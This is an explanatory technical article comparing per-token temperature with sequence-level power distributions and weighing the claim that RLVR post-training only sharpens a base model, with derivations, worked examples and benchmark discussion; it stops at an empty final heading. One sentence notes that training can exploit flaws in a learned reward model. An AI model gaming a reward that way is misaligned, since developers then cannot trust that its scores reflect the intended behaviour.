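# Token-level temperature, sequence-level power distributions and the claim that post-training only sharpens a language model

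## Language model sampling, post-training and the claim that tuning only sharpens

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every possible next piece. To produce a response, software draws one piece at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Developers first train the model to predict ordinary text, then train it further to answer questions, follow instructions and solve problems. Researchers disagree about what the further training does. Some claim that it only sharpens the model, meaning that it adds no new abilities and only moves probability toward responses that were already likely. Whether this is true depends on what "sharpen" means, because people use the word for at least two different operations on probabilities.

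### Tokens, likelihood and temperature

The pieces of text are tokens: words, parts of words or single characters from a fixed vocabulary, which in current models often has 100,000 entries or more. Write $x$ for the prompt and $y = (y_1, \dots, y_T)$ for a response of $T$ tokens. The model supplies the probability of each token given everything before it, and the chain rule of probability multiplies these into a probability for the whole response:

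$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

Drawing tokens one after another from the unmodified model therefore draws each complete response with exactly this probability.

The product shrinks quickly. A response of 500 tokens, each with probability 0.8, has a probability below $10^{-48}$. Researchers therefore work with its logarithm, the log-likelihood, which is a sum over tokens and here comes to about −112. Extra tokens can only lower that sum, so long responses tend to score below short ones. Many papers divide the sum by the number of tokens to get an average, or report perplexity, the exponential of the negative average. Since a long response can have a low total but a high average, calling it "likely under the base model" is ambiguous unless the measure is specified.

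Temperature is the usual control on randomness. At temperature $\tau$, the sampler raises each next-token probability to the power $1/\tau$ and divides by the sum, so the results add up to one. Suppose a model has to continue "The weather today is" and has only three candidates, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. At $\tau = 0.5$ the exponent is 2, so these become 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04. Dividing by their sum, 0.38, gives about 0.658, 0.237 and 0.105.

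| Next token | τ = 1 | τ = 0.5 | τ = 0.25 | τ → 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sunny | 0.500 | 0.658 | 0.866 | 1 |
| cold | 0.300 | 0.237 | 0.112 | 0 |
| wet | 0.200 | 0.105 | 0.022 | 0 |

Lowering the temperature makes likely tokens even more likely relative to unlikely ones, without changing their ranking. As the temperature approaches zero, sampling approaches greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. *Reliability Under Randomness* (2026) explains that one reason to lower the temperature is to reduce sampling from the unreliable tail of the distribution, where very improbable tokens are occasionally chosen and can derail the text. Nucleus sampling, or top-p sampling, instead discards all but the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities reach a chosen total, such as 0.95.

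### The power distribution

The same exponent can act on whole responses instead of single tokens. For an exponent $\alpha$ above 1, the power distribution is

$$p_\alpha(y \mid x) = \frac{p(y \mid x)^\alpha}{Z_\alpha(x)}, \qquad Z_\alpha(x) = \sum_{y'} p(y' \mid x)^\alpha .$$

Sampling every token at temperature $\tau = 1/\alpha$ generally gives a different distribution from the sequence-level power distribution with exponent $\alpha$. *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* (2026) points out that this is because the sum that normalizes each token's probabilities depends on the text generated so far.

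The logarithm of the numerator is easy to compute by running the model over the response, adding up the log-probabilities and multiplying by $\alpha$. The normalizer $Z_\alpha$ is the obstacle because it sums over every possible response. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) caps responses at 3,072 tokens. With a vocabulary of 100,000, there are $10^{15{,}360}$ sequences of that length alone, too many for any computer to go through. But $Z_\alpha$ cancels when one divides the power probabilities of two responses. If one response is twice as likely as another under the original model, it is 16 times as likely at $\alpha = 4$. Practical samplers for the power distribution work from these relative weights.

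### Base models, post-training and reinforcement learning

A base model is a language model trained only to predict text. It continues a prompt in the manner of its training data, so it may not answer a question. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives the example of a base model that might follow a question about the capital of France with more questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy. Some papers use the term more loosely, for any model that a later stage of training started from. Karan and Du count Phi-3.5-mini-instruct among their base models, although its developers had already tuned it to follow instructions. A comparison with such a model can show only the effect of the last stage of training.

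Post-training is all the later training that changes how the model behaves. Lambert divides it into three kinds. Instruction tuning trains the model to imitate example answers, token by token. Preference tuning shifts whole responses toward those that people rate more highly, often using a second model that predicts the ratings. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, rewards answers that pass an automatic check, and most of the argument about sharpening concerns this kind. Distillation, which is training on answers written by a stronger model, is harder to explain as sharpening because those answers can contain text that the base model would almost never produce. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) makes the best-known argument that RLVR stays within the limits of the base model, but it does not extend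 that argument to distillation.

In RLVR, a program checks each response and returns a reward, typically 1 if the final answer matches the reference or the code passes its tests, and 0 otherwise. Each round of training samples several responses to each of many problems and adjusts the model to make the correct ones more probable, often reusing problems from earlier rounds. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to this kind of training, notes that a program returns the same score every time and costs almost nothing to run, whereas a learned reward model is an approximation with flaws that training can exploit. However, the task must be checkable, which rules out most open-ended writing and advice. The reward does not depend on how probable the response was under the base model, so nothing in the definition of RLVR makes it a form of sharpening. Any sharpening would come from how the training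 runs in practice.

GRPO, short for Group Relative Policy Optimization, is a common algorithm for RLVR. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it as a cheaper alternative to an older method that had to train a second large model to estimate how well each response should score. GRPO samples a group of responses to the same problem and uses the group's own average as the yardstick. From each reward it subtracts the group mean, then divides by the group's standard deviation:

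$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)} .$$

With two correct responses out of eight, the mean is 0.25, each correct response gets about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The update makes the tokens in the correct responses more probable and those in the wrong ones less probable. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so the problem's rewards contribute nothing to the update. GRPO can reward only what the model already manages to produce, which is the mechanical reason to suspect sharpening. This doesn't prove that GRPO only sharpens, because the model changes during training. Practice on easier problems may make a first success on a hard one more likely, and many small updates can add up to a response that the base model would hardly ever have given. The original algorithm also penalizes the model for drifting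 away from a reference copy. According to Lambert, many later recipes for reasoning models drop that penalty, which leaves less to hold the trained model near its starting point.

### pass@k and the benchmarks

Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled responses is correct, so pass@1 is ordinary average accuracy. Pass@1 barely distinguishes a model that never solves a problem from one that solves it with probability 0.01 per attempt. Pass@256 separates them clearly, because the second model has about a 92 percent chance of solving the problem at least once in 256 attempts.

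Drawing exactly $k$ samples and looking for a success gives a noisy estimate. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, instead draw a larger number $n$, count the $c$ correct ones, and compute the chance that a random choice of $k$ among them includes a success:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \bigg/ \binom{n}{k},$$

averaged over problems. With eight samples, two of them correct, the estimate of pass@4 is 1 − 15/70, or 0.79. The tempting shortcut of plugging the observed success rate into $1 - (1 - 0.25)^4$ gives 0.68, and Chen and colleagues show that the shortcut is biased. They also advise choosing the temperature to suit $k$, since varied samples help when a single success is enough. A comparison at large $k$ is therefore partly a comparison of sampling settings.

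Yue and colleagues use pass@k to find out which problems a model can solve at all. A high pass@k does not mean that a user would get the right answer, because a person or program still has to pick the correct response out of the $k$.

Five benchmarks recur in this literature.

| Benchmark | Contents | How a response scores |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 500 competition problems from the test portion of the 12,500-problem MATH dataset | final answer matches the reference |
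| AIME | an American high-school mathematics competition, 30 problems a year | final answer, a whole number from 0 to 999 |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 difficult questions in physics, chemistry and biology | choice among four options |
| HumanEval | 164 handwritten programming problems | code passes all unit tests, 7.7 per problem on average |
| IFEval | about 500 prompts with checkable instructions, such as a minimum word count | a program checks each instruction |

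These benchmarks differ in how well they suit pass@k. Blind guessing among four options reaches a pass@16 of about 99 percent, so large-$k$ results on GPQA mean little unless someone also examines the reasoning. A guessed program almost never passes every test. Mathematics answers are harder to guess than multiple-choice options but easier than working programs, so Yue and colleagues read samples of the reasoning behind correct answers to hard problems. AIME is also small, and one problem in a single year's exam is worth more than three percentage points. Some researchers therefore pool several years. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses the 120 problems from 2022 to 2025.

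### Three versions of the sharpening claim

The most literal version is the exact-power claim: the post-trained model *is* a power of its base model. If $q$ is the trained model, then for some $\alpha$ above 1,

$$\log q(y \mid x) = \alpha \log p(y \mid x) - \log Z_\alpha(x).$$

If post-training only raises the base model's distribution over responses to a power $\alpha$ and renormalizes it, then plotting the log-likelihoods of many responses to one prompt under the trained model against those under the base model must give a straight line with slope $\alpha$. A curve or a change in the ranking of two responses would count against the claim, as would a slope that varies between prompts if the claim is about a single exponent. Karan and Du describe the debate as being about whether the trained distribution is simply a "sharper" version of the base distribution. They offer the power distribution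 as one natural way to make that idea precise, but do not claim that post-training follows it exactly. Taken literally, the claim also implies that where the base model gives a wrong response a higher probability than a right one, post-training increases the ratio of their probabilities, whereas RLVR pushes the other way.

The rank claim drops the formula and holds only that post-training mainly favors responses the base model already ranks high, by whatever amount. *DeepSeekMath* contained an early version, suggesting that reinforcement learning works by "boosting the correct response from TopK" and adds little to fundamental capability. A few reversals in rank are compatible with the claim, but it would count against the claim if training regularly lifted low-ranked responses past many higher-ranked ones, especially if the lifted responses accounted for much of the gain in accuracy. Any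 such test has to specify whether responses are ranked by total or average log-likelihood, since the two orders can disagree.

The coverage claim is that the post-trained model solves no problem that the base model would not solve with enough samples. Yue and colleagues are its main proponents, for RLVR as practiced at the time. Evidence against it would be problems that the post-trained model solves but the base model fails to solve in a large, fixed number of attempts. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) treats the base model's pass@256 as its working limit, so a trained model with a higher pass@256 counts as going beyond the base model. Equal scores would not show whether the claim is true, because two models can solve the same number of problems without solving the same ones.

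The coverage claim is definite only if it specifies how many samples count as "enough". Without truncation such as top-p, a language model gives every token a probability above zero, so with unlimited samples it would eventually produce any response, and the claim could never fail. Yue and colleagues concede that at an astronomical $k$ even random tokens would produce a correct solution, and they base their argument on budgets of 128 to 1,024 attempts. Zhang and colleagues caution, however, that a finite pass@k doesn't reveal the full set of solutions a model can generate.

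The different versions of the claim need separate evidence, as a made-up example shows. Suppose a base model has three possible responses to a problem: two wrong ones with probabilities 0.60 and 0.39, and a correct one with probability 0.01. Raising the distribution to the fourth power cuts the correct response's probability to less than one in ten million. If RLVR works, it raises that probability close to 1. On this problem the exact-power claim is false, and so is the rank claim, because the least likely response has become the most likely. The coverage claim still holds, since 256 samples from the base model would probably have included the correct response. Evidence for coverage therefore doesn't show that training acts like a power, and a failure of the power formula doesn't show that training taught the model anything new.

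### Diversity and what a base model can already do

Sharpening moves probability to a few favored responses and away from all the others, some of which may be correct solutions of another kind, or the only correct solution to a problem on which the favored response is wrong. The usual training objective does not prevent this, because a model that always gives the same correct proof receives as much reward as one that varies among twenty correct proofs. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) notes that maximizing average reward can leave a model with much of its probability on single outputs. That may be fine for someone who wants one answer, but it is a loss for anyone who samples hundreds of candidates and uses a program to pick the best, or who wants several different ideas.

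The sharpening claim also affects how to judge a base model. If training mostly sharpens, the base model already had the ability, and a low score on single attempts understates it. Better sampling might then bring out that ability without training. This possibility drew wide attention when Karan and Du reported that approximate sampling from a power of the base distribution nearly matched GRPO on some reasoning tasks. The coverage claim matters most to anyone testing a model before release. If it holds at some practical sampling budget, testers could sample heavily from the base model to find an upper limit on what later RLVR could make it do. If it is false, a base model that fails every attempt could still succeed after one training run.

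Whether post-training only sharpens a model may also depend on how much post-training it gets. Lambert long described post-training as elicitation, meaning that it draws out potential the base model already has. He now expects that view to hold mainly for lighter recipes, since the reinforcement learning behind frontier models uses a growing share of the compute. For DeepSeek-R1, the model that made RLVR famous, this stage took 147,000 GPU-hours, compared with 2.8 million for training the base model.

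## Proof that per-token temperature does not sample from a power of the sequence distribution

Lowering the temperature to 1/α is not equivalent to raising the probabilities of whole responses to the power α. Karan and Du call equating the two a common misconception. Both operations use the same exponent, but temperature renormalizes at each token, while the power distribution renormalizes once over all responses. This difference alone can reverse which of two responses is more likely. *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* (2026) calls the two operations local and global annealing.

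### One normalizer against many

The prompt stays fixed throughout, so the formulas below leave it out. Write $y_{<t}$ for the tokens before position $t$. At that position, per-token temperature 1/α draws from

$$r_\alpha(y_t \mid y_{<t}) = \frac{p(y_t \mid y_{<t})^\alpha}{z_t(y_{<t})}, \qquad z_t(y_{<t}) = \sum_{v} p(v \mid y_{<t})^\alpha ,$$

where $v$ runs over the vocabulary. The probability of a whole response is the product of these terms over all positions. By the chain rule, the numerators multiply to $p(y)^\alpha$. The denominators multiply as well and stay in the formula:

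$$r_\alpha(y) = \frac{p(y)^\alpha}{\prod_{t} z_t(y_{<t})}, \qquad \text{whereas} \qquad p_\alpha(y) = \frac{p(y)^\alpha}{Z_\alpha}.$$

The two distributions have identical numerators, so they agree only if the product of the per-step normalizers is the same for every response the model can produce. Meng, Xie and Chen (2026) give the proof in this form in *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning*. Shih, Sadigh and Ermon (2023) had already noted the difference in *Long Horizon Temperature Scaling*, where they called the usual per-token method "myopic" and trained models to imitate the sequence-level version instead.

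The size of each normalizer depends on how sure the model is at that step. If only one token is possible, $z_t$ is 1. With two equally likely candidates and α = 2 it is 1/2, and with a hundred it is 1/100. Dividing by a small number makes the result larger, so per-token temperature gives a response a bonus for every uncertain step it passes through. The power distribution gives no such bonus. Rearranging the two formulas gives

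$$p_\alpha(y) = r_\alpha(y) \cdot \frac{\prod_t z_t(y_{<t})}{Z_\alpha},$$

so one can turn the cooled distribution into the power distribution by multiplying the bonuses back out, which is how the sampler in *Power-SMC* (2026) corrects its drafts.

The two methods agree at α = 1, where both leave the model unchanged. They also agree when every response is a single token, as when a model answers a multiple-choice question with one letter and stops, because there is then only one normalizer. The third case is when all responses have the same length and the probabilities at each position do not depend on the earlier tokens. In ordinary text the probabilities do depend on the earlier tokens, so the product of the normalizers varies from one response to the next.

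### An example with three responses

Suppose a model can produce only three responses, each two tokens long: *ab* with probability 0.44, and *ba* and *bb* with probability 0.28 each. Take α = 2.

For the power distribution, we square the three probabilities to get 0.1936, 0.0784 and 0.0784. Dividing by their sum, 0.3504, raises the probability of *ab* to about 0.55. For per-token temperature, the first token is originally *a* with probability 0.44 and *b* with probability 0.28 + 0.28 = 0.56. At temperature 1/2, we square and renormalize these to get 0.38 for *a* and 0.62 for *b*. The second token is certain after *a*, and the two candidates after *b* remain equally likely at temperature 1/2.

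| Response | Base model | Power, α = 2 | Temperature 1/2 | Product of per-step normalizers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *ab* | 0.44 | 0.553 | 0.382 | 0.507 |
| *ba* | 0.28 | 0.224 | 0.309 | 0.254 |
| *bb* | 0.28 | 0.224 | 0.309 | 0.254 |

Lowering the per-token temperature has made the base model's most likely response *less* likely. As the last column shows, the responses that begin with *b* have an uncertain second step, which halves their product of normalizers and so doubles their share relative to *ab*.

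The mismatch grows at lower temperatures. At α = 4, the power distribution gives *ab* a probability of 0.75, while temperature 1/4 gives it 0.28. As α goes to infinity, the power distribution always produces *ab*, but per-token temperature becomes greedy decoding, which picks *b* first and ends with a response of probability 0.28. Shih and colleagues pointed out that a temperature of zero need not find the most likely sequence. In this example, temperature 1/2 also lowers the average log-likelihood of a sampled response under the base model, from −1.07 for ordinary sampling to −1.10, while the power distribution raises it to −1.02.

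No other per-token temperature reproduces the power distribution at α = 2. Changing the temperature never changes the ranking of candidates at a step, so *b* remains more likely than *a* as the first token at every temperature, whereas the power distribution gives *a* a probability of 0.55 as the first token.

These numbers are a corrected version of an example from Karan and Du's 2025 preprint. The three possible responses there have probabilities 0.40, 0.25 and 0.25, which add up to only 0.90. Dividing each by 0.90 gives 0.444, 0.278 and 0.278, roughly the figures above. The error does not affect their conclusion, because multiplying all the probabilities by the same factor leaves every comparison between them unchanged.

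The effect also appears when the most likely responses are tied. Shih and colleagues imagine a model choosing an action from "tap cabinet", "tap door" and "close door", each with probability 0.3, with the remaining 0.1 going to irrelevant answers. Lowering the temperature to remove the irrelevant answers also removes most of the "close door" answers, because the two "tap" actions share a first word, which has probability 0.6. If the irrelevant 0.1 all sits on one other answer that starts with a different word, temperature 1/4 gives "close door" about 6 percent and each "tap" action 47 percent. The power distribution with α = 4 gives all three about 33 percent. Per-token temperature would also have given the three actions equal probabilities if they had begun with different verbs. The probabilities it produces therefore depend partly on which responses share their opening words.

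Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026), in *Reasoning with Sampling: Cutting at Decision Points*, prove that the distribution produced by per-token temperature and the power distribution can be almost disjoint, even for responses of two tokens. In their construction, the first token *b* is $R$ times as likely as *a*, but *a* has a single possible continuation while *b* has $N$ equally likely ones. With α = 2, $R$ = 10 and $N$ = 10,000, the base model starts with *a* about 9 percent of the time. Temperature 1/2 cuts that to 1 percent, while the power distribution raises it to 99 percent. This constructed worst case rules out any general guarantee that lowering the temperature approximates the power distribution, but it doesn't measure the gap for a real model on a real prompt.

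### The lookahead factor

To draw from the power distribution token by token, a sampler needs its probabilities at each single step. Let $s$ be a candidate for the next token and $u$ a complete continuation after it. The probability of $s$ under the power distribution is the total powered weight of all responses that begin with $y_{<t}$ and $s$, divided by the total over all candidates. The chain rule splits each powered probability into three factors:

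$$p(y_{<t}, s, u)^\alpha = p(y_{<t})^\alpha \; p(s \mid y_{<t})^\alpha \; p(u \mid y_{<t}, s)^\alpha .$$

The first factor is the same for every candidate and cancels. What remains is

$$p_\alpha(s \mid y_{<t}) = \frac{p(s \mid y_{<t})^\alpha \, \zeta_t(s)}{\sum_{s'} p(s' \mid y_{<t})^\alpha \, \zeta_t(s')}, \qquad \zeta_t(s) = \sum_{u} p(u \mid y_{<t}, s)^\alpha .$$

Without $\zeta_t$, this is the rule for per-token temperature. The correct rule multiplies each cooled probability by the lookahead factor $\zeta_t(s)$ and renormalizes. *Scalable Power Sampling* (Ji, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) proves this decomposition. *Explore Broadly, Reason Sharply* (2026) calls the lookahead factor the powered continuation mass. The factor equals 1 when only one continuation is possible and shrinks as the probability spreads over more continuations.

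In the example, $\zeta(a)$ is 1 and $\zeta(b)$ is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5. The weights for the first token are 0.1936 × 1 = 0.1936 for *a* and 0.3136 × 0.5 = 0.1568 for *b*. Normalizing them gives *a* the correct probability, 0.55.

Karan and Du describe the same difference as one between a power of sums and a sum of powers. A token's probability is the sum of the probabilities of all complete responses that could continue from it. Per-token temperature raises this sum to the power α, whereas the power distribution raises the probability of each complete response to the power α before summing, so a token cannot get a large weight just from having many unlikely continuations.

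At the last position, the only continuation is the empty one, with probability 1. The lookahead factor is therefore 1 for every candidate, and the two methods use the same probabilities, as Ji and colleagues note. "Last position" here means that the length limit leaves room for only one more token. If the model could either stop or carry on, the lookahead factor would still have to account for the possible continuations. The agreement also holds only for a given preceding text. In the example, both methods choose the second token after *b* with even odds, but they reach *b* with different frequencies.

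At earlier positions in the text, the factor, like $Z_\alpha$, is a sum over too many sequences to compute exactly. It equals the average of $p(u \mid y_{<t}, s)^{\alpha-1}$ over continuations drawn from the base model, so a sampler can estimate it from a few trial continuations, as some faster samplers do. But the next-token probabilities alone do not determine it. Two openings can have identical next-token probabilities under the base model but very different continuations, and the power distribution then needs different next-token probabilities after each. Tomihari and Sato (2026), in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, conclude that no token-level rule that takes little compute can reproduce the power distribution without information about possible continuations.

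### The gap in terms of entropy

Tomihari and Sato also give an exact formula for how much the two methods disagree about any pair of candidate tokens. It uses Rényi entropy, a measure of how widely a distribution spreads its probability. For a distribution $c$ and an order α other than 1,

$$H_\alpha(c) = \frac{1}{1-\alpha} \log \sum_{u} c(u)^\alpha .$$

At every order, a distribution with one certain outcome has entropy 0, and one with $N$ equally likely outcomes has entropy $\log N$. As the order α approaches 1, the formula approaches Shannon entropy. Higher orders give more weight to the most likely outcomes and less to the unlikely ones. At order 2, the entropy is minus the logarithm of the probability that two independent draws give the same outcome.

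Let $c_s$ be the base model's distribution over complete continuations after token $s$. The sum inside the logarithm is then the lookahead factor, so $\zeta_t(s) = \exp\big((1-\alpha) H_\alpha(c_s)\big)$. Now compare two candidates $a$ and $b$ by their odds, meaning the probability of $a$ divided by that of $b$. The cooled probabilities cancel, which leaves

$$\frac{\text{odds of } a \text{ against } b \text{ under the power distribution}}{\text{odds of } a \text{ against } b \text{ at temperature } 1/\alpha} = \exp\Big((\alpha - 1)\big(H_\alpha(c_b) - H_\alpha(c_a)\big)\Big).$$

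In the example, the continuation after *a* is certain and has entropy 0, while the two equally likely continuations after *b* have entropy log 2. At α = 2 the formula gives exp(log 2) = 2. Direct calculation gives odds of 0.1936/0.1568 = 1.235 under the power distribution, which is twice the odds of 0.1936/0.3136 = 0.617 at temperature 1/2. At α = 4 the same difference in entropy changes the odds by a factor of 8.

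Entropies of long continuations can differ by far more than log 2. A difference of 5 nats (the unit of entropy when using natural logarithms) between two candidates would change their odds at α = 4 by a factor of exp(15), or about 3.3 million, which is enough to outweigh almost any difference in their next-token probabilities.

This sensitivity can favor a wrong answer, because the entropy is over strings and not over meanings. Suppose a model is 90 percent likely to solve a problem correctly but has 100 equally likely ways to word the solution, and is 10 percent likely to give a wrong answer that it always words the same way. Each correct wording has probability 0.009, against 0.1 for the wrong answer. At α = 4 the power distribution gives the wrong answer more than 99 percent of the time. Per-token temperature would almost always give a correct one, provided the first token determines which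 solution the model is writing. Zhou and colleagues note, as a limitation of token-level entropy, that many strings can express one meaning. The power distribution's preference for concentrated continuations therefore helps only where the concentration comes from the reasoning and not from a stock phrase.

### Pivotal tokens

Karan and Du argue that the lookahead factor helps with reasoning because a few tokens, known as pivotal tokens, determine how a solution turns out. According to Zhou and colleagues, the Phi-4 technical report introduced a search for tokens that substantially change the probability of a correct final answer, and the model's developers used those tokens to build training examples. A choice of proof method may be pivotal in this sense, because once the model has written "by induction", most of what follows works out the consequences.

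Karan and Du study two extreme kinds. A positive pivotal token has exactly one possible continuation. A negative pivotal token spreads its probability evenly over $N$ continuations. Let $w_+$ and $w_-$ be the probabilities of the two tokens. Both methods prefer the positive token if it is the more likely of the two. They disagree when

$$\frac{w_-}{N^{\,1-1/\alpha}} < w_+ < w_- .$$

In that range, temperature favors the negative token and the power distribution favors the positive one. The three-response example falls inside it, since 0.56/√2 is 0.396 and *a* has probability 0.44. The range widens quickly with $N$. At α = 4 and $N$ = 16, the power distribution favors the positive token if it is more than 1/8 as likely as the negative one, and at $N$ = 10,000 that threshold falls to 1/1,000. The entropy of a real token's continuations is seldom at either extreme, 0 or $\log N$. Tomihari and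 Sato's formula also covers the values in between, and substituting 0 and $\log N$ into it gives Karan and Du's threshold.

Karan and Du call this behavior an implicit bias toward planning, and "immensely valuable for reasoning tasks". They argue that a wrong token can look good on average but trap the model among unlikely continuations, and they cite work linking abrupt decision points to failures of reasoning. The mathematics supports their claim that the power distribution avoids such traps. But they define pivotal tokens by likelihood alone, whereas the Phi-4 definition refers to correctness. If a model picks the wrong method and then carries it out with complete confidence, the token that committed it to that method is a positive pivotal token in Karan and Du's sense, and the power distribution will favor it. Whether the lookahead factor improves answers therefore depends on whether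 the continuations a model is confident in are usually correct, which cannot be established by derivation.

### The preference for short responses

The exponent α magnifies the disadvantage that long responses already have in total log-likelihood. Suppose each token has probability 0.9. A response of 100 tokens has a log-likelihood of −10.5, and one of 200 tokens has −21.1. The difference of about 10.5 nats makes the shorter response roughly 38,000 times as likely under the base model. At α = 4, the difference grows to 42 nats, a factor of about 2 × 10¹⁸.

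The power distribution with exponent 4 quadruples the penalty for length, while a per-token temperature of 1/4 nearly removes it. Suppose that at each step one token has probability 0.9 and a single alternative has the other 0.1. Temperature 1/4 raises the likelier token's probability to 0.99985, so 100 extra tokens lower the sequence's log-probability by only 0.015 nats. The difference comes entirely from the per-step normalizers.

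Long responses are individually unlikely but very numerous. Their number makes up for their low individual probabilities under the base model, where the probabilities of all the continuations after a given token add up to 1, but not under the power distribution. The lookahead factor for stopping is 1, the largest value it can take. If carrying on means 100 more steps of the kind just described, its lookahead factor at α = 4 is (0.9⁴ + 0.1⁴)¹⁰⁰, or about exp(−42.1). The power distribution therefore makes stopping more likely than carrying on whenever the base model's probability of stopping is more than about 1/37,500 of its probability of carrying on. That ratio may well be lower in the middle of a sentence, but it could easily be higher after a bare answer with no working.

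Real text is less uniform than this. *On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection* (2026) reports that average log-probability rises steadily over the course of a response, as the model adapts to the preceding text. Later tokens therefore lower the response's log-likelihood by less than earlier ones, and a long response can be more likely than a shorter one if its tokens are likely enough. For example, 200 tokens at probability 0.95 have a log-likelihood of −10.3, slightly higher than the −10.5 for 100 tokens at 0.9.

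In practice, approximate power samplers have not produced noticeably short responses. On MATH500, Karan and Du found that responses from Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 600 tokens with ordinary sampling and 679 with their power sampler. *When are likely answers right?* (2026) found similar lengths across sampling methods for Qwen3-8B, except that beam search produced very long responses. Beam search keeps several high-scoring partial responses at each step. In the same paper, drawing many responses and keeping the most likely typically gave shorter text than power sampling. The longer responses may have consisted of more predictable tokens, or the samplers may stop well short of the true power distribution, where the preference for brevity would be stronger. Average lengths cannot distinguish between these explanations.

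The usual likelihood plots cannot do this either, because they divide by length. Karan and Du's histogram of response likelihoods and Tomihari and Sato's experiments both use per-token averages, although the theory in both papers concerns the total. Raising the average likelihood to a power would remove the penalty for length, but it would also define a different target distribution, with a different normalizer and ranking of responses.

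## The theory of self-improvement as sharpening

Several research groups have reported that language models improve by training on their own outputs, without human labels or a program that checks answers. This training cannot teach a model a fact it did not already contain, because processing data cannot add information about anything outside the data, a basic result of information theory called the data-processing inequality. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) accept this limit in *Self-Improvement in Language Models* and argue that the gain is computational. The model's probabilities may already single out good responses that ordinary sampling rarely produces, and self-training lets the model produce them with little computation. Similarly, a large number determines its prime factors, but finding them can take an enormous amount of computation.

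A single pass through the model gives a response's log-likelihood, but finding the most likely response is much harder. Huang and colleagues prove that this problem is NP-hard, so no efficient method can solve every case unless P equals NP. Their proof builds an artificial model whose most likely output solves max-cut, the problem of splitting a network's nodes into two groups with as many links as possible between them. This is a worst case, and the problem may be easier for real language models.

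Huang and colleagues call any score that comes from the model itself a self-reward, and define sharpening as any process that moves probability toward responses with a higher self-reward. This definition covers more than raising a distribution to a power. Their theorems use the simplest self-reward, the total log-likelihood log *p*(*y* | *x*), and they acknowledge tacitly assuming that the most likely response is worth finding. The theorems concern how to reach likely responses, whether or not those responses are correct.

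### The definition of a sharpened model

Let $y^*(x)$ be the base model's most likely response to prompt $x$, or the set of them if several tie. A trained model $q$ is (ε,δ)-sharpened if

$$\Pr_{x}\big[\, q(y^*(x) \mid x) \ge 1-\delta \,\big] \ge 1-\epsilon ,$$

where the outer probability is over the prompts the model will face. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, the trained model must give the base model's favorite response at least 90 percent of the time, on at least 95 percent of prompts.

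This target is far more extreme than a power distribution with a moderate exponent. Suppose a prompt has two possible responses and one is 10 percent more likely than the other. At α = 4, the more likely response has a probability of only 0.59, and raising that to 0.9 requires an exponent of about 23.

Sharpening a model enough to raise a response's probability above 1/2 lets greedy decoding find that response, because each of its tokens must then also have a probability above 1/2 given the tokens before it. In the earlier three-response example, greedy decoding misses *ab* under the base model but would find it under the power distribution with α = 2, where *ab* has a probability above 1/2.

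### Two training methods and the role of coverage

Huang and colleagues analyze two methods. The first uses best-of-N sampling. For each of many prompts, it draws N responses from the base model and keeps the one with the highest score, which here means the most likely one. It then fine-tunes the model to imitate the responses it kept. The second method is reinforcement learning with the self-reward in place of a human rating or a correctness check, plus a penalty for moving away from the base model.

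Best-of-N can find the favorite response only if it turns up among the draws. If its probability is 0.01, about 300 draws will include it 95 percent of the time. Huang and colleagues summarize the difficulty over all prompts with a coverage coefficient,

$$C = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\frac{1}{p(y^*(x) \mid x)}\right].$$

Because *C* is an average of reciprocals, it depends mostly on the prompts where the favorite response has the lowest probability. If that probability is 0.5 on half the prompts and one in a million on the other half, *C* is about 500,000.

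Their main guarantee for fine-tuning on best-of-N samples is that the method produces an (ε,δ)-sharpened model, with failure probability at most ρ, from a total number of samples of order

$$\frac{C \,\log(|\Pi|/\rho)\, \log(1/\delta)}{\delta\,\epsilon^2},$$

where |Π| is the number of different models that training could produce. One factor of 1/ε comes from the number of prompts. The other comes from the draws per prompt: at most a fraction ε of prompts can have a reciprocal above *C*/ε, so somewhat more than *C*/ε draws will find the favorite on nearly all the others. Huang and colleagues also prove a lower bound for every method that only samples from the base model and reads off likelihoods. In the worst case such a method needs a number of samples proportional to *C*/ε², up to logarithmic factors, so for a fixed δ the best-of-N method is close to optimal. A method that decides separately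 for each prompt when to stop drawing falls outside this bound and needs only 1/ε in place of 1/ε². It stops early on prompts where a very likely response has already appeared.

The reinforcement learning version can work with just two responses per prompt, but near-ties make it harder to train. If the two most likely responses have almost the same probability, their self-rewards barely differ, and training must be extremely precise to separate them. Best-of-N avoids this problem because it picks the likelier response however small the margin. Reinforcement learning, however, can explore by trying responses that the base model rarely gives. Huang and colleagues prove that exploration can remove the dependence on coverage, with an exponential improvement for a simple class of models whose log-probabilities are linear in known features. They call that result "quite stylized", and it does not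 automatically carry over to transformers.

With both kinds of training, the network may also be unable to represent the sharpened distribution. Huang and colleagues construct a two-token model that has a unique most likely response, but no model of the same design, even with larger weights, can give that response a probability above 1/2. Searching at inference time avoids this problem because it doesn't change the network.

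The coverage requirement is hard to meet for long text, because any particular long response is usually far too improbable to appear in a feasible number of draws. Huang and colleagues therefore extend their theorems to responses that are nearly as likely as the best one, which helps if there are enough of them. They also cite evidence that models usually produce a good answer within a moderate number of attempts. But in that evidence any wording of a correct answer is a success, while the coefficient includes only the most likely strings. The theory can explain why sampling more and keeping the likeliest response moves a model in a certain direction, but it does not establish that 50 samples of a long solution come close to the most likely one.

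### What Huang and colleagues measured

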